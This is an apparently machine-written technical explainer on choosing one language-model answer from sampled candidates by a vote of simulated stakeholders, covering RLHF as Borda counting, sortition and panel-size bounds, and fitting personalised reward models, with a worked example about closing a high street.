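# Choosing one answer from many sampled candidates by a vote of simulated stakeholders

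## How the procedure works and where it came from

Voting by simulated stakeholders is a way to get a single answer from a language model when the people the answer affects would disagree about it. The model writes many candidate answers to one request. Simulated voters then score or rank the candidates. Each voter is a model that predicts how a particular person or type of person would judge a text. A voting rule combines their judgements to pick one winner, which the user receives word for word. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set during training) do not change during the procedure.

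The method joins two fields that had little contact until recently. One is the engineering of language models at inference time, when a trained model is in use. The other is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision. The method has no agreed name. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) calls the selection step "democratic filtering", while the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, which drafts common-ground statements for groups, as a simulated election.

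### Sampling, scoring and voting

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and starting again, so the probability of a whole answer y to a request x is a product of single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Whether a model gives the same answer on every run depends on how each token is chosen. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time methods, describes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The council should" a model gives "close" a probability of 0.4, "trial" 0.3 and "keep" 0.1. Greedy decoding picks "close" on every run, while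 sampling picks "trial" in about three runs out of ten. The model conditions each later token on the words already chosen, so one early draw can lead two answers to opposite conclusions. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, which controls how much repeated samples vary.

With several samples in hand, something has to choose among them. The usual chooser is a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns one number predicting how much people would like the answer. Engineers fit it to comparisons in which people saw two answers and marked the better one. The standard assumption about such data, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

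P(a preferred to b) = e^{u(a)} / (e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)})

Here u is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73 per cent of comparisons. Best-of-N samples N answers, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one.

The voting procedure samples N candidates, as best-of-N does, but replaces the single scorer with V simulated voters, because a single score can represent only one opinion. The voters' judgements fill a table with V rows and N columns, in which each row is one voter's ballot and each column is a candidate. The voting rule uses the whole table to select one candidate.

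### The high street

Suppose a city runs an assistant, and the council asks it to draft the city's position on closing the high street to cars. Before submitting the request, the council has to decide who votes and how to count the votes. It chooses 30 residents to simulate, made up of shopkeepers, bus passengers, people who park there and people who live above the shops. For some, it has only a persona, a written description that goes into a model's prompt so that the model answers as that person. Others have compared texts for the council before, so it can fit a personalised reward model to each person's judgements.

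The frozen model then receives the request 16 times and produces 16 candidates of about 300 tokens each (a little over 200 words), or 4,800 tokens in total. These candidates are the slate (N = 16), and the 30 residents are the electorate (V = 30). Perhaps five of the drafts propose the same closure from ten to four in slightly different words. Social choice theorists call candidates clones when every voter ranks them next to each other, and Freedman points out that language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses.

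Now every simulated resident judges every draft. Part of three ballots might look like this, with made-up scores out of ten:

| Simulated resident | Draft 3: closed at all hours | Draft 7: closed 10 to 4, deliveries outside those hours | Draft 11: closed on Saturdays, six-month trial | Draft 14: open, with wider pavements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café owner with a morning delivery | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
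| Wheelchair user who arrives by car | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Student who cycles | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A complete set of scores has 480 entries. The council could also keep only each voter's ranking, so the café owner's ballot over these four drafts would be 7, 11, 14, 3. Or it could ask each voter to compare drafts two at a time. With 16 drafts, that means 120 comparisons per voter and 3,600 in total.

The last step is to count the votes. The three residents in the table have three different favourites, so the winner can depend on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots over three options in which three well-known rules elect three different winners. Whichever rule the council adopts, the assistant returns the winning draft unchanged, so the answer can't mention parking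 for disabled drivers if none of the 16 drafts does.

### Majority voting and synthesis

The word "vote" already had a meaning in this corner of engineering. To solve a maths problem, a program can sample many solutions and return the most common final answer, a technique called self-consistency. *Score × Decoder* (2026) writes it as

a* = argmax over a of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ans(yᵢ) = a]

where ans(yᵢ) is the final answer in sample yᵢ and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If nine of 16 solutions end in 42, the program returns 42. The samples do double duty here as candidates and as voters, and there is no electorate apart from them.

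Self-consistency works when many samples can reach the same answer. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) associates it with tasks that have few possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Sixteen drafts about a high street are 16 different strings with one vote each. Weighting each sample by a score does not help much because, as *Score × Decoder* notes, the weighted vote reduces to best-of-N when the candidates are nearly all unique, so the choice again depends on a single scorer. Sorting the drafts by position and counting them would measure how readily the model writes in favour of closure, but would give no information about how many residents want it.

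A more closely related method, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), consults simulated people at the time of use. Milli and colleagues proposed it in 2026 in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*. The model selects a reference population that suits the question, asks simulated members of it for open-ended judgements, and writes a single new response that synthesises these judgements and discloses whom it consulted. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) envision a pool of about 1,000 simulated individuals, from which the system queries about ten for a given prompt.

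On the high street, SAGE would combine the café owner's point about delivery hours with the wheelchair user's point about parking in a seventeenth text. This text might well be better than all 16 drafts, but nobody, real or simulated, would have voted on it. Kraiczy and colleagues prove their guarantees for the choice of whom to consult and leave the synthesis to future work. Milli and colleagues also have a different aim. They want to show a user the range of views so that the user can decide, whereas a council that must publish one position needs a procedure that settles on one text.

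### The vote inside ordinary training

Most assistants have already been trained on something like a vote. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people comparing pairs of outputs. Engineers fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons and then adjust the language model's weights until its outputs score well.

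Conitzer and colleagues argue that this is a social choice, even if nobody intended one. The people who compared the outputs disagree, but the reward model has to give each output a single number, and any method of computing that number favours some people's judgements over others'. Social choice theory studies the same questions for elections, including who takes part, what criteria they use, and how their judgements are combined. In RLHF, recruitment practice and the loss function determine the answers.

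Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved which voting rule the loss function amounts to. It is the Borda count, under which a candidate earns, from each ballot, one point for every rival ranked below it. For pooled comparisons they define it as

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b)

with A the set of possible answers and p(a, b) the share of comparisons that a wins against b. Their theorem is that the fitted reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

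Maximum-likelihood fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's total wins predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula equal its recorded wins. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more recorded wins must end up with a higher score. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which orders answers by their total wins over all rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to represent any scoring. No working reward model meets those conditions exactly, so standard practice approximates the Borda count, and the theorem does not establish how closely any given product follows it.

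Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. In a case with invented numbers, 80 per cent of users gain one point from the other content and nothing from the grant information, while the remaining 20 per cent gain ten points from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The average benefit is 2 points for the grant information and 0.8 for the other content. But the reward model ranks the other content first, because it wins 80 per cent of comparisons and the comparisons don't record how much each user gains.

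An explicit vote would not by itself help the low-income students. If 24 simulated high-income users and six low-income ones each submit a ranking and the majority decides, the grant loses again. But the six ballots are now visible, so whoever runs the system can give those voters more weight or ask for scores instead of rankings. Adding up scores, though, requires assuming that one person's ten points mean the same as another's.

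In place of the hidden vote Conitzer and colleagues sketch several designs, and the one they call more radical is the procedure described above. It drops fine-tuning and simulates the collective choice each time a request comes in. With yᵢ for the i-th of N candidates, f_j for the features of the j-th of V evaluators, ψ for a model that predicts an evaluator's rating and C for the voting rule, the response is

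y* = C( ψ(x, f_j, yᵢ) for all i ≤ N and j ≤ V )

The paper is a position paper, and its authors did not build or test the design.

### What an explicit vote buys

Freedman's main argument for making the vote explicit is that people can then audit and adjust it. If the high-street draft causes an outcry, the council can look up how the simulated café owner ranked it, rerun the same 30 ballots under another rule, or add ten tenants and vote again. Under RLHF, fixing the problem would require collecting new comparisons and retraining the model, and even then nobody could identify which comparison made the difference.

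For her proof of concept, she built juries of 30 simulated jurors with moral outlooks that she specified by hand for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each jury voted on the same lists of responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The 16th-century and 21st-century juries elected different responses to all three questions under each of the four voting rules she tried. The experiment shows that changing the electorate can change the output without changing the language model. No real people judged the responses, so it does not test whether a living population would endorse the result.

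Evidence from real participants is less encouraging, at least about the counting rule. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested different formulas for combining predicted agreement within a small group on people in the United Kingdom. These included one that maximises the average and one that considers only the most dissenting member. They found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. A counting rule that anyone can inspect may still have little effect if the candidates are much alike or the predictions are coarse.

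The procedure's openness is also limited. The council can read a ballot, but the simulated voter that cast it is usually a neural network, and its reasoning is as hard to check as any other model's. If the frozen model that generates the candidates is an ordinary assistant, RLHF has already shaped which drafts it tends to write, so the preferences hidden in that training influence the candidates before the open vote begins. Conitzer and colleagues' radical design avoids this by using a model that has had only its initial training on text. They also note that such models may produce repetitive or harmful output, which is why companies adopted RLHF, so the council would give up a good deal of polish to keep RLHF from influencing the candidates.

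### Lineage

The idea of letting predicted preferences vote predates chatbots. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, point to "virtual democracy", in which researchers between 2018 and 2020 learned stakeholders' preferences about dilemmas such as kidney exchange and aggregated the predictions over a fixed set of options. Language models made it possible to generate the options too. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind sampled 16 consensus statements and returned the one with the highest combined predicted agreement. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, prompted a model to play the stakeholders and compare candidate messages in pairs. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in October 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*,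 turned predictions into ranked ballots and counted them with an established election method, in a study with 5,734 participants. Both DeepMind systems used fine-tuned generators, so neither only chose among a frozen model's outputs. By 2026, researchers were studying the counting step itself. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, note that such systems use a voting rule to choose the statement, and ask what that choice should guarantee when the supply of possible statements is practically infinite. Freedman's pipeline, from the same year, leaves the generator unchanged and makes both the jury and the voting rule replaceable.

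## Deciding who is simulated and how many voters are needed

The council could have chosen its 30 simulated residents in several ways, and the method affects a small group's chance of being included. If we assume for now that every simulated voter judges exactly as the real person would, errors can come only from who is in the electorate. The council then faces the same problem as organisers of citizens' assemblies, who pick a few dozen people by lot to deliberate for a whole population. Researchers call this way of choosing people sortition, and their results also apply to simulated electorates.

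### Four ways to fill 30 seats

Take an invented city of 200,000 adults, 4 per cent of whom hold a disabled parking permit. In a simple random draw every adult has the same chance of selection, and permit holders get 1.2 of the 30 seats on average. The probability that they get exactly j seats is

P(j) = C(30, j) × 0.04^j × 0.96^(30−j)

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j seats out of 30. They get no seat in 29 per cent of draws, one in 37 per cent, two in 22 per cent and three or more in 12 per cent. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) makes the general point that a uniform draw is proportional in expectation, which is little comfort to a group that misses out on the day. The council would need 74 seats to give permit holders a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

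The formula treats the draws as independent, although a council would not seat the same resident twice. This hardly matters in a large population. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) bounds the chance of any repeat by the number of pairs of seats divided by the population. Here that bound is 435 / 200,000, or about 0.2 per cent.

A stratified sample gives each group seats in proportion to its share of the population, rounded up or down, and fills them at random from within the group. Permit holders then always have one or two of the 30 seats. This guarantees that they are represented, but a single vote will decide the result only when the other 29 are nearly balanced.

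The council could instead name its stakeholder groups and give them equal numbers of seats. Freedman did this for a jury that mixed her three historical periods, drawing jurors at random within each one. If the council names six groups, including permit holders, then permit holders get five seats, which is 17 per cent of the vote for 4 per cent of the city. Five voters can also show that permit holders disagree among themselves, which one voter can't. To keep this variety without giving permit holders extra power, the council can count each of their five ballots as 0.24 of a vote and each of the others as 1.15, which restores the population shares. The weakness of this method is that it doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to name.

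The last option is to weight groups by how much the decision affects them. If group g makes up a share s_g of the city and has a stake a_g in the outcome, it gets

seats for g = V × s_g a_g / Σ_h s_h a_h

Permit holders get nine seats if their stake is set at ten times that of other residents, and three seats if it is set at three times. Freedman writes that the jury should represent the stakeholders a decision affects, but she doesn't propose a way to measure how much it affects them, and her experiment uses no such weights. The council would have to choose the multiplier itself, and anyone who wanted a different result would dispute it.

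| Way of filling 30 seats | Seats for a group that is 4% of the city | Chance of no seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1.2 on average | 29% |
| Stratified by permit | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Equal seats for six named groups | 5 if named | 0 if named |
| Weighted by stake, three times others' | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted by stake, ten times others' | 9 | 0 |

The council can fit simulated voters only to people who agreed to supply data, so it cannot draw from the whole city as assumed so far. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in real panels, where only a fraction of the people invited accept and acceptance rates differ between demographic groups. If permit holders volunteer at half the rate of everyone else, they make up 2 per cent of the volunteers, and a random draw of 30 has a 54 per cent chance of including none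 of them. Flanigan and colleagues estimate how likely each volunteer was to take part, then adjust the selection so that everyone's chance of representation is again close to equal, while still meeting demographic quotas.

### Which traits to balance

Stratification works only on the traits the organiser measures, and a panel has too few seats to cover every combination of many traits. Seven yes-or-no traits make 128 combinations, more than four times the number of seats, so organisers usually set a separate quota for each trait. *Boosting Sortition* points out that a panel can meet these quotas and still leave out a specific subgroup, such as high-income black women.

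In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary demographic quotas also balance opinions. Their pool was 1,151 survey respondents in the United Kingdom who had reported their demographics, party and level of concern about climate change. They drew 250 panels of 40 from this pool under each of several schemes and measured how far each panel's distribution of climate concern was from the pool's. Their measure was total variation distance, the share of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the two distributions to match.

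| Scheme | Mean distance from the pool | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| The same, plus party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than chance. Adding party barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated in this pool. Only a quota on climate concern made a large difference, and this held when the researchers varied the panel size and the strictness of the quotas. The exact distances apply to this one pool, but the result counts against building an electorate from census categories. Before the council simulates anyone, it should ask residents what they think about closing the high street and stratify on the answers.

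People also seem to care more about shared opinions than shared demographics. Kalayci and colleagues showed respondents pairs of invented panel members and asked which would represent them better. For a general-purpose assembly, a mismatch in party reduced support for a candidate more than any other mismatch. For a climate assembly, when respondents saw both party and climate concern, party again mattered most, and climate concern mattered more than every demographic trait. Respondents judged only individuals, so the results do not show whether people would regard a whole panel chosen this way as legitimate.

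Quotas can also fail through rounding. In this study's scheme, each category could be one seat above or below its target. With 30 seats, the target for permit holders would be one, so a panel with none would still pass.

### How many voters one winner needs

With a larger electorate, the result depends less on which voters happen to be drawn. Freedman drew each of her 30-member juries 200 times and recorded how often the most frequent winner won. On the question about marriage, with only first choices counted, it won in 98 per cent of the draws for the 16th-century jury but in only 47 per cent for the jury that mixed three centuries. The gap between these invented juries illustrates that 30 voters can settle a question on which most people agree but may not settle one that divides them.

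Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, work out how many voters a panel needs when it must pick one option. They place people and options in a common space, where a person's distance from an option measures how much that person dislikes it. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. They then divide that option's total distance from the entire population by that of the best available option. The expected ratio, in the worst possible arrangement of people and options, is called the distortion, and a value of 1 means the panel's choice is as good as the best option.

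For a random panel they prove that the distortion is at most 1 + ε, for ε up to 1, once the panel is large enough. With V for the number of voters and N for the number of candidates, the main condition in their proof is

V ≥ (25 / (2ε²)) × ln(144N / ε)

The condition does not depend on the size of the population. For the council's 16 drafts and ε = 0.5, it requires 423 voters after rounding up to a multiple of three, as the proof requires. For ε = 1, which allows the winner to be twice as far from the population as the best draft, it requires 99. An electorate of 30 is too small for either, and has only the weaker guarantee of a distortion of at most 3, which holds for any lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of being chosen.

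These are worst cases. When Caragiannis and colleagues ran random panels of up to 40 people on real survey datasets, one from Austria and one from the US, the distortion fell quickly towards 1. But they calculated the distances from respondents' recorded traits and used other respondents as the options, so nobody in those tests judged a text. An electorate of 30 probably has less distortion than its guarantee allows, but how much less depends on how opinions in the city are distributed.

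Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any rule that always picks the same panel from the same population can have a distortion close to 5 when the panel is small. A council that handpicks 30 residents, however carefully, therefore loses the bound of 3 that a lottery provides.

A lottery can still produce a very unrepresentative panel. If 30 people in the city want one option and everyone else wants another, a random draw could seat exactly those 30. To rule this out, Caragiannis and colleagues analyse Fair Greedy Capture, a method that *Boosting Sortition* introduced. For 30 seats, it grows a ball around every person at the same speed until some ball contains one thirtieth of the population. It draws one person from that ball at random, sets the rest of the ball aside and repeats the process with the people who remain. Everyone still has the same chance of a seat, and no panel can do worse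 than 127 times the optimum. This bound is weak, but under a simple random draw the ratio can grow with the population, to about 6,700 in this city. The method also gives any close-knit group of at least one thirtieth of the city a voter with views near its own, so permit holders would get such a voter if they thought alike.

### How many people to simulate for a set of views

Kraiczy and colleagues ask a related question for SAGE, which writes one answer from several simulated viewpoints. Their population-transfer theorem gives the number of people, n, to simulate so that k responses chosen to represent those n people also represent a population of n_H:

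n = (1 / (2ε²)) × ln(2k·n_H / δ)

Here δ is the chance that the random sample fails, and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee covers it. A group is entitled to ℓ of the k responses if it makes up at least ℓ/k + ε of the population and its members all like some response that the set left out. With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a like-minded group needs 13 per cent of the population to be entitled to one response and 23 per cent to be entitled to two.

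For each person, the proof uses groups of the people whose views are nearest to theirs, each just large enough to be entitled to one response, two responses and so on. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample's average strays from the population's, shows that the chance that a given group is too small in the sample is at most 2e^(−2nε²). There are at most k·n_H such groups, so the chance that any of them is too small is at most 2k·n_H·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula. Population size has little effect on n because n grows only with its logarithm.

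For 8 billion people, k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the logarithm is 28.8 and the factor in front of it is 555.6, so n is 15,997. Kraiczy and colleagues give roughly 9,000 for this example, which is probably a slip, since the formula gives that figure for ε = 0.04. For the city of 200,000, the same settings give 10,110, so a population 40,000 times smaller reduces the number of simulations by only a little more than a third.

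The representation that carries over is approximate. The theorem assumes that a person's view and a response are both arrows of length one, and that the person's rating of the response is the cosine of the angle between them. A rating of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no agreement. If every member of an entitled group is within an angle β of the response that was left out, the theorem guarantees the group its share of responses within 4β. For β = 10°, members who would have rated the missing response at least 0.98 get something they rate at least 0.77. For β = 20° the ratings are 0.94 and 0.17, and from 22.5° the guaranteed rating is zero or lower, so the guarantee is useful only to groups whose members think very much alike.

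The guarantee also covers only one request at a time. Using the same sample of voters for a million requests fixed in advance, with the same overall risk of failure, requires multiplying the quantity inside the logarithm by a million. For the world population, that raises n to about 23,700.

This theorem applies to a set of viewpoints, not a single winner. With k = 1, a group would need a share of at least 1 + ε, which is more than the entire population, so the guarantee covers no one. It doesn't help with an electorate of 30 either. With n = 30 and k = 10, the formula for the city gives ε = 0.55, so only a group with at least 65 per cent of the population would be guaranteed one of the ten responses. The council should use the bound from Caragiannis and colleagues to decide how many voters it needs. It could use the population-transfer theorem to decide how many residents to keep in the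 pool from which it picks them.

### Picking a few voters for each request

Consulting thousands of simulated people on every request takes a lot of computation, so Kraiczy and colleagues use a router that picks a few to suit the question.

1. A small model reads a summary of each simulated person together with the request. It predicts where that person's answer would lie in a space in which people tend to agree with answers close to their own. No simulated person has written anything yet.
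2. Each of the n people receives a budget of 1, and the price of a place is n/k. In a pool of 310 with ten places, a place costs 31.
3. A ball grows around every person at the same speed. When the people inside some ball have enough budget left between them to pay the price, the person at its centre gets a place and they pay for it.
4. The balls keep growing until all k places have gone. Only the chosen people then write full answers.

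A group that makes up a fifth of the pool holds a fifth of the money, so it can buy two of ten places if its members' positions are close together. If the simulations are faithful, an error of up to η degrees in the predicted positions adds at most 4η degrees to the angle within which the guarantee holds.

The more familiar tool is k-means, which divides points into k clusters to minimise the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. It can give a large group too few places. Kraiczy and colleagues give an example with six people and three places, in which four people share one view and the other two each hold a different one. K-means puts a centre on each of the three views, so two thirds of the people get one third of the places. Forcing the clusters to be equal in size does not fix the problem. In another of their examples, nine people have three places. Three people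 hold a central view, and two stand at each of three corners. Each balanced cluster combines one central person with the two people at one corner, so the places go to the corners and the central group gets none.

Proportional routing can also leave out dissenters. Run on the six people, the router first gives the majority two places. The two dissenters then have a combined budget of 2, exactly what a place requires, but the first ball to reach them both is centred on another member of the majority, so all three places go to the same view. The rule protects groups of at least 1/k of the pool, and each dissenter is only a sixth of it.

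The same thing happened in one of the tests. The tests used two groups of simulated people. The first was based on 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on one another's. That session had only four questions, so the researchers had a language model write 1,000 more on related topics. The second was based on 992 posts and 4,567 users from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers sampled 300 of those users for the evaluation. With both groups, and for every k from 3 to 10, the router met the proportionality condition on a larger share of test questions than k-means or random choice did. All three did worse as k grew. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect this is because a larger k entitles smaller groups to a place, and errors in the predicted positions affect small groups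 more.

One Remesh question was whether pension funds may consider ethics at some cost to returns. About 80 per cent of the simulated answers were yes. With four places, the router returned four versions of yes, which met the condition because opponents were less than a quarter of the pool. K-means and random choice both included opponents and did not meet it. A router with ten places can't be relied on to include permit holders, who are 4 per cent of the city, because its threshold is 10 per cent. A council that wants to hear from them would need at least 25 places or a reserved seat.

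The tests measured how well the chosen answers represented the other simulated answers, and no real person judged them. The tests also assume that one distance can describe how people relate to views. Kalayci and colleagues checked a similar assumption by trying to predict which panel member a respondent would choose. For the general-purpose assembly, a single weighted distance was right about 73 per cent of the time for people outside the training data, compared with 67 per cent for counting shared traits and 74 per cent for a far larger model that adapted to each respondent. However, a distance that is the same in both directions cannot reproduce one pattern in the choices. People who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred a representative who shared their level of concern, while fairly concerned people had no comparable preference for their own level over a higher one.

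### Keeping the electorate current

An electorate that matched the city when the council recruited it will become outdated. Freedman proposes a sliding window. In every round, perhaps each quarter, the operator recruits r new people at random, fits a simulated voter to each and discards the voters who joined ω or more rounds ago. The electorate then consists of the voters from the last ω rounds, so its size is V = ω × r.

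She describes each voter by a direction, meaning the relative weight the person puts on a few shared components of taste, and the population by how these directions are distributed. To compare electorate and population she uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that voters would have to move for one distribution to become the other. Two voters with opposite values are 2 apart. If the population moves by at most δ per round (δ is now a speed of drift, no longer a probability of failure), then

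distance from today's population ≤ estimation + sampling + (ω − 1)δ / 2

Estimation is the average error in the voters' fitted directions. Sampling is the error from having a limited number of voters. The last term, staleness, is at most δ on average with a window of three rounds, because the newest third of the voters is up to date, the middle third is at most δ behind and the oldest third is at most 2δ behind.

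A longer window holds more voters but keeps them for longer, so some length is best. Suppose that r = 10, that estimation contributes 0.10 and that δ = 0.02. Freedman expects the sampling error to shrink slowly as the electorate grows, at close to the fifth root of its size when there are six components. Taking it to be exactly V^(−1/5), a made-up constant, gives this:

| Window (rounds) | Voters | Sampling | Staleness | Total with estimation |
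|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 240 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

The best window here is eight rounds. If opinion moved five times as fast, the best window would be two rounds. Most of the error in the first three rows is sampling error, and halving it would take 32 times as many voters, so for an electorate of 30 the age of the voters usually matters less than sampling error.

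The bound limits the distance between two distributions of values, but a small distance does not guarantee the same winner, because a few ballots can decide a close vote. It also measures values only through the shared components, which are fixed from the start. If a new tram line gave residents a reason to care about something those components don't capture, the electorate could miss it no matter how often the council recruited.

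## Making simulated voters and collecting their ballots

Once the 30 residents are chosen, the council needs a model of each one that can judge a draft. The kind of model it can build depends on what it knows about the resident. Two options are a persona and a personalised reward model. If the resident has written down an opinion, a language model can also calculate how probable each draft would be as a restatement of that opinion.

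### Prompting with a description, a survey or a statement

A persona takes the least work to make and needs no data from any real person. Chooi and colleagues took theirs from a published collection of 1,000 synthetic people whose design drew on the US census. The entry for one, a 72-year-old nurse from Missouri, gives her income, religion, party and personality scores, and mentions that she collects vintage medical equipment. She had to vote on the Electoral College, among other topics, but her entry doesn't mention it, so the model had to infer her view from what it had learned about people like her. The main weakness of a persona is that it cannot capture how someone differs from others who fit the same description.

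Personas built from a survey on the matter being decided leave the model less to guess, though they lack anything the survey didn't ask about. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in which 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich. The students had also rated how much they cared about nature, culture and transport, and how much a project's district and cost mattered to them. The researchers turned each student's record into a few sentences saying, for example, that the student lives in the Nord district, strongly prefers transport projects and doesn't mind the cost. They left out personal demographics, partly to avoid stereotyping. Adding these personas reduced some of the biases in the models' votes and could bring the votes closer to the students' own. Asking the models to reason about their interests first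 did not improve their predictions.

The council could also include the resident's own words in the prompt, such as a letter from the café owner complaining about a seven o'clock milk delivery. The letter gives the model the owner's reasons as well as a position, but only on subjects the owner chose to raise. The next section discusses how closely any of these prompted voters match real people.

### Fitting a reward model to one person's choices

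A reward model for one resident would normally need far more judgements than one resident will supply. Low-rank reward modelling gets round this by sharing most of the model between people. Freedman uses it for her jurors, and writes the reward model of person n as

R_n = w_n · V

V is a list of K basis functions, shared by everyone, that each map a text to a number. The K weights in w_n set how much each function counts for person n. The name comes from linear algebra. A table of every person's score for every text would normally need a separate number in each cell, but here it is the product of a table of weights with K columns and a table of basis-function values with K rows, so its rank is at most K.

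Suppose K is 2, where one basis function measures how much room a draft gives pedestrians and the other measures how easily vehicles can still get in. With invented feature values, the three residents from the earlier example could have the weights and scores below.

| Draft | Room on foot | Vehicle access | Café owner (1, 0.8) | Wheelchair user (0.2, 1) | Student (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
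| 3: closed at all hours | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 1.8 |
| 7: closed 10 to 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 11: closed on Saturdays | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 14: open, wider pavements | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The café owner's score for draft 11, for example, is 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3. Two numbers per person are enough to reproduce the order of all three original ballots.

To learn w for a new resident, the council shows that person pairs of texts and records the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the resident prefers text i to text j depends only on the difference in features, d = V(i) − V(j):

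P = 1 / (1 + e^{−w·d})

The fit chooses the w that minimises

Σ −ln P + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the recorded choices and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The first term is small when the weights make the recorded choices probable. The second is a penalty on large weights, which Freedman needs because a few comparisons may all be consistent with the same weights. Doubling those weights would then always improve the fit, and they would grow without limit.

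Take two of the café owner's choices, draft 7 over draft 3 and draft 7 over draft 14. The feature differences are (−0.5, 2) and (1.5, −1.5). With λ = 0.5, Freedman's setting, the best weights satisfy

w = Σ (1 − P) d

so each choice pulls w towards its own difference, and pulls harder the less probable the current weights make it. Solving this numerically gives w = (0.42, 0.23), with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.57 for the two choices. The scores for drafts 7, 11, 3 and 14 are then 0.64, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.35. The fit has put draft 11 in the right place although the owner never judged it. It has drafts 3 and 14 the wrong way round, so it agrees with the owner's real ballot on five pairs out of six. Asking the owner to compare those two drafts would probably correct the mistake, which is why the choice of questions matters when each person answers only a few.

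V stays fixed, so adding a resident requires estimating only K numbers, without retraining the shared model. Freedman cites 2025 work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a new user's weights. Learning V is the demanding part, because it takes a large set of comparisons from many people, each labelled with the person who made it. The original technique requires weights to be zero or more, but Freedman drops this condition so that one person can dislike a feature that another likes.

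She tested the fitting step on simulated people. For each person, she drew six true weights, generated 20 choices with Bradley–Terry noise, and fitted new weights to those choices. She then checked how often the fitted and true weights put two responses in the same order on questions not used in the fit. They agreed on 91 per cent of pairs for her 16th-century cohort, 86 per cent for the 20th and 90 per cent for the 21st. Ten responses to a question make 45 pairs, so a typical ballot had about four pairs in the wrong order even in the best cohort.

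The features in this test were synthetic too. Two separate runs of the language model Claude Opus 5 scored each response on six moral concerns, such as care and authority. The simulated people judged responses by exactly the six features that the fit used, so errors could come only from noise, the penalty and the small number of choices. Real people may also care about things outside the list, so agreement with them would probably be lower.

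A reward model of this kind gives the same score to any texts that have the same features. In Freedman's slate on women's rights, the first two responses have identical scores on all six concerns, so every juror scores them equally, whatever the juror's weights, even though one argues mainly from unjust customs and the other from rights that belong to persons. When V is learned from data, the differences the model misses are harder to find, because the basis functions need not correspond to anything a person could name.

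The size of the scores can also mislead. Multiplying a resident's weights by ten makes every score ten times as large but leaves the ranking unchanged. Freedman notes that the length of w in the fit measures how consistently a person's choices follow the features, not how strongly the person feels. Adding up raw scores would give extra power to residents who answered consistently. It would also favor those who answered more questions, because the penalty shrinks their weights less. Freedman avoids this problem by passing only rankings to the vote.

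### Using the probability of the draft as a vote

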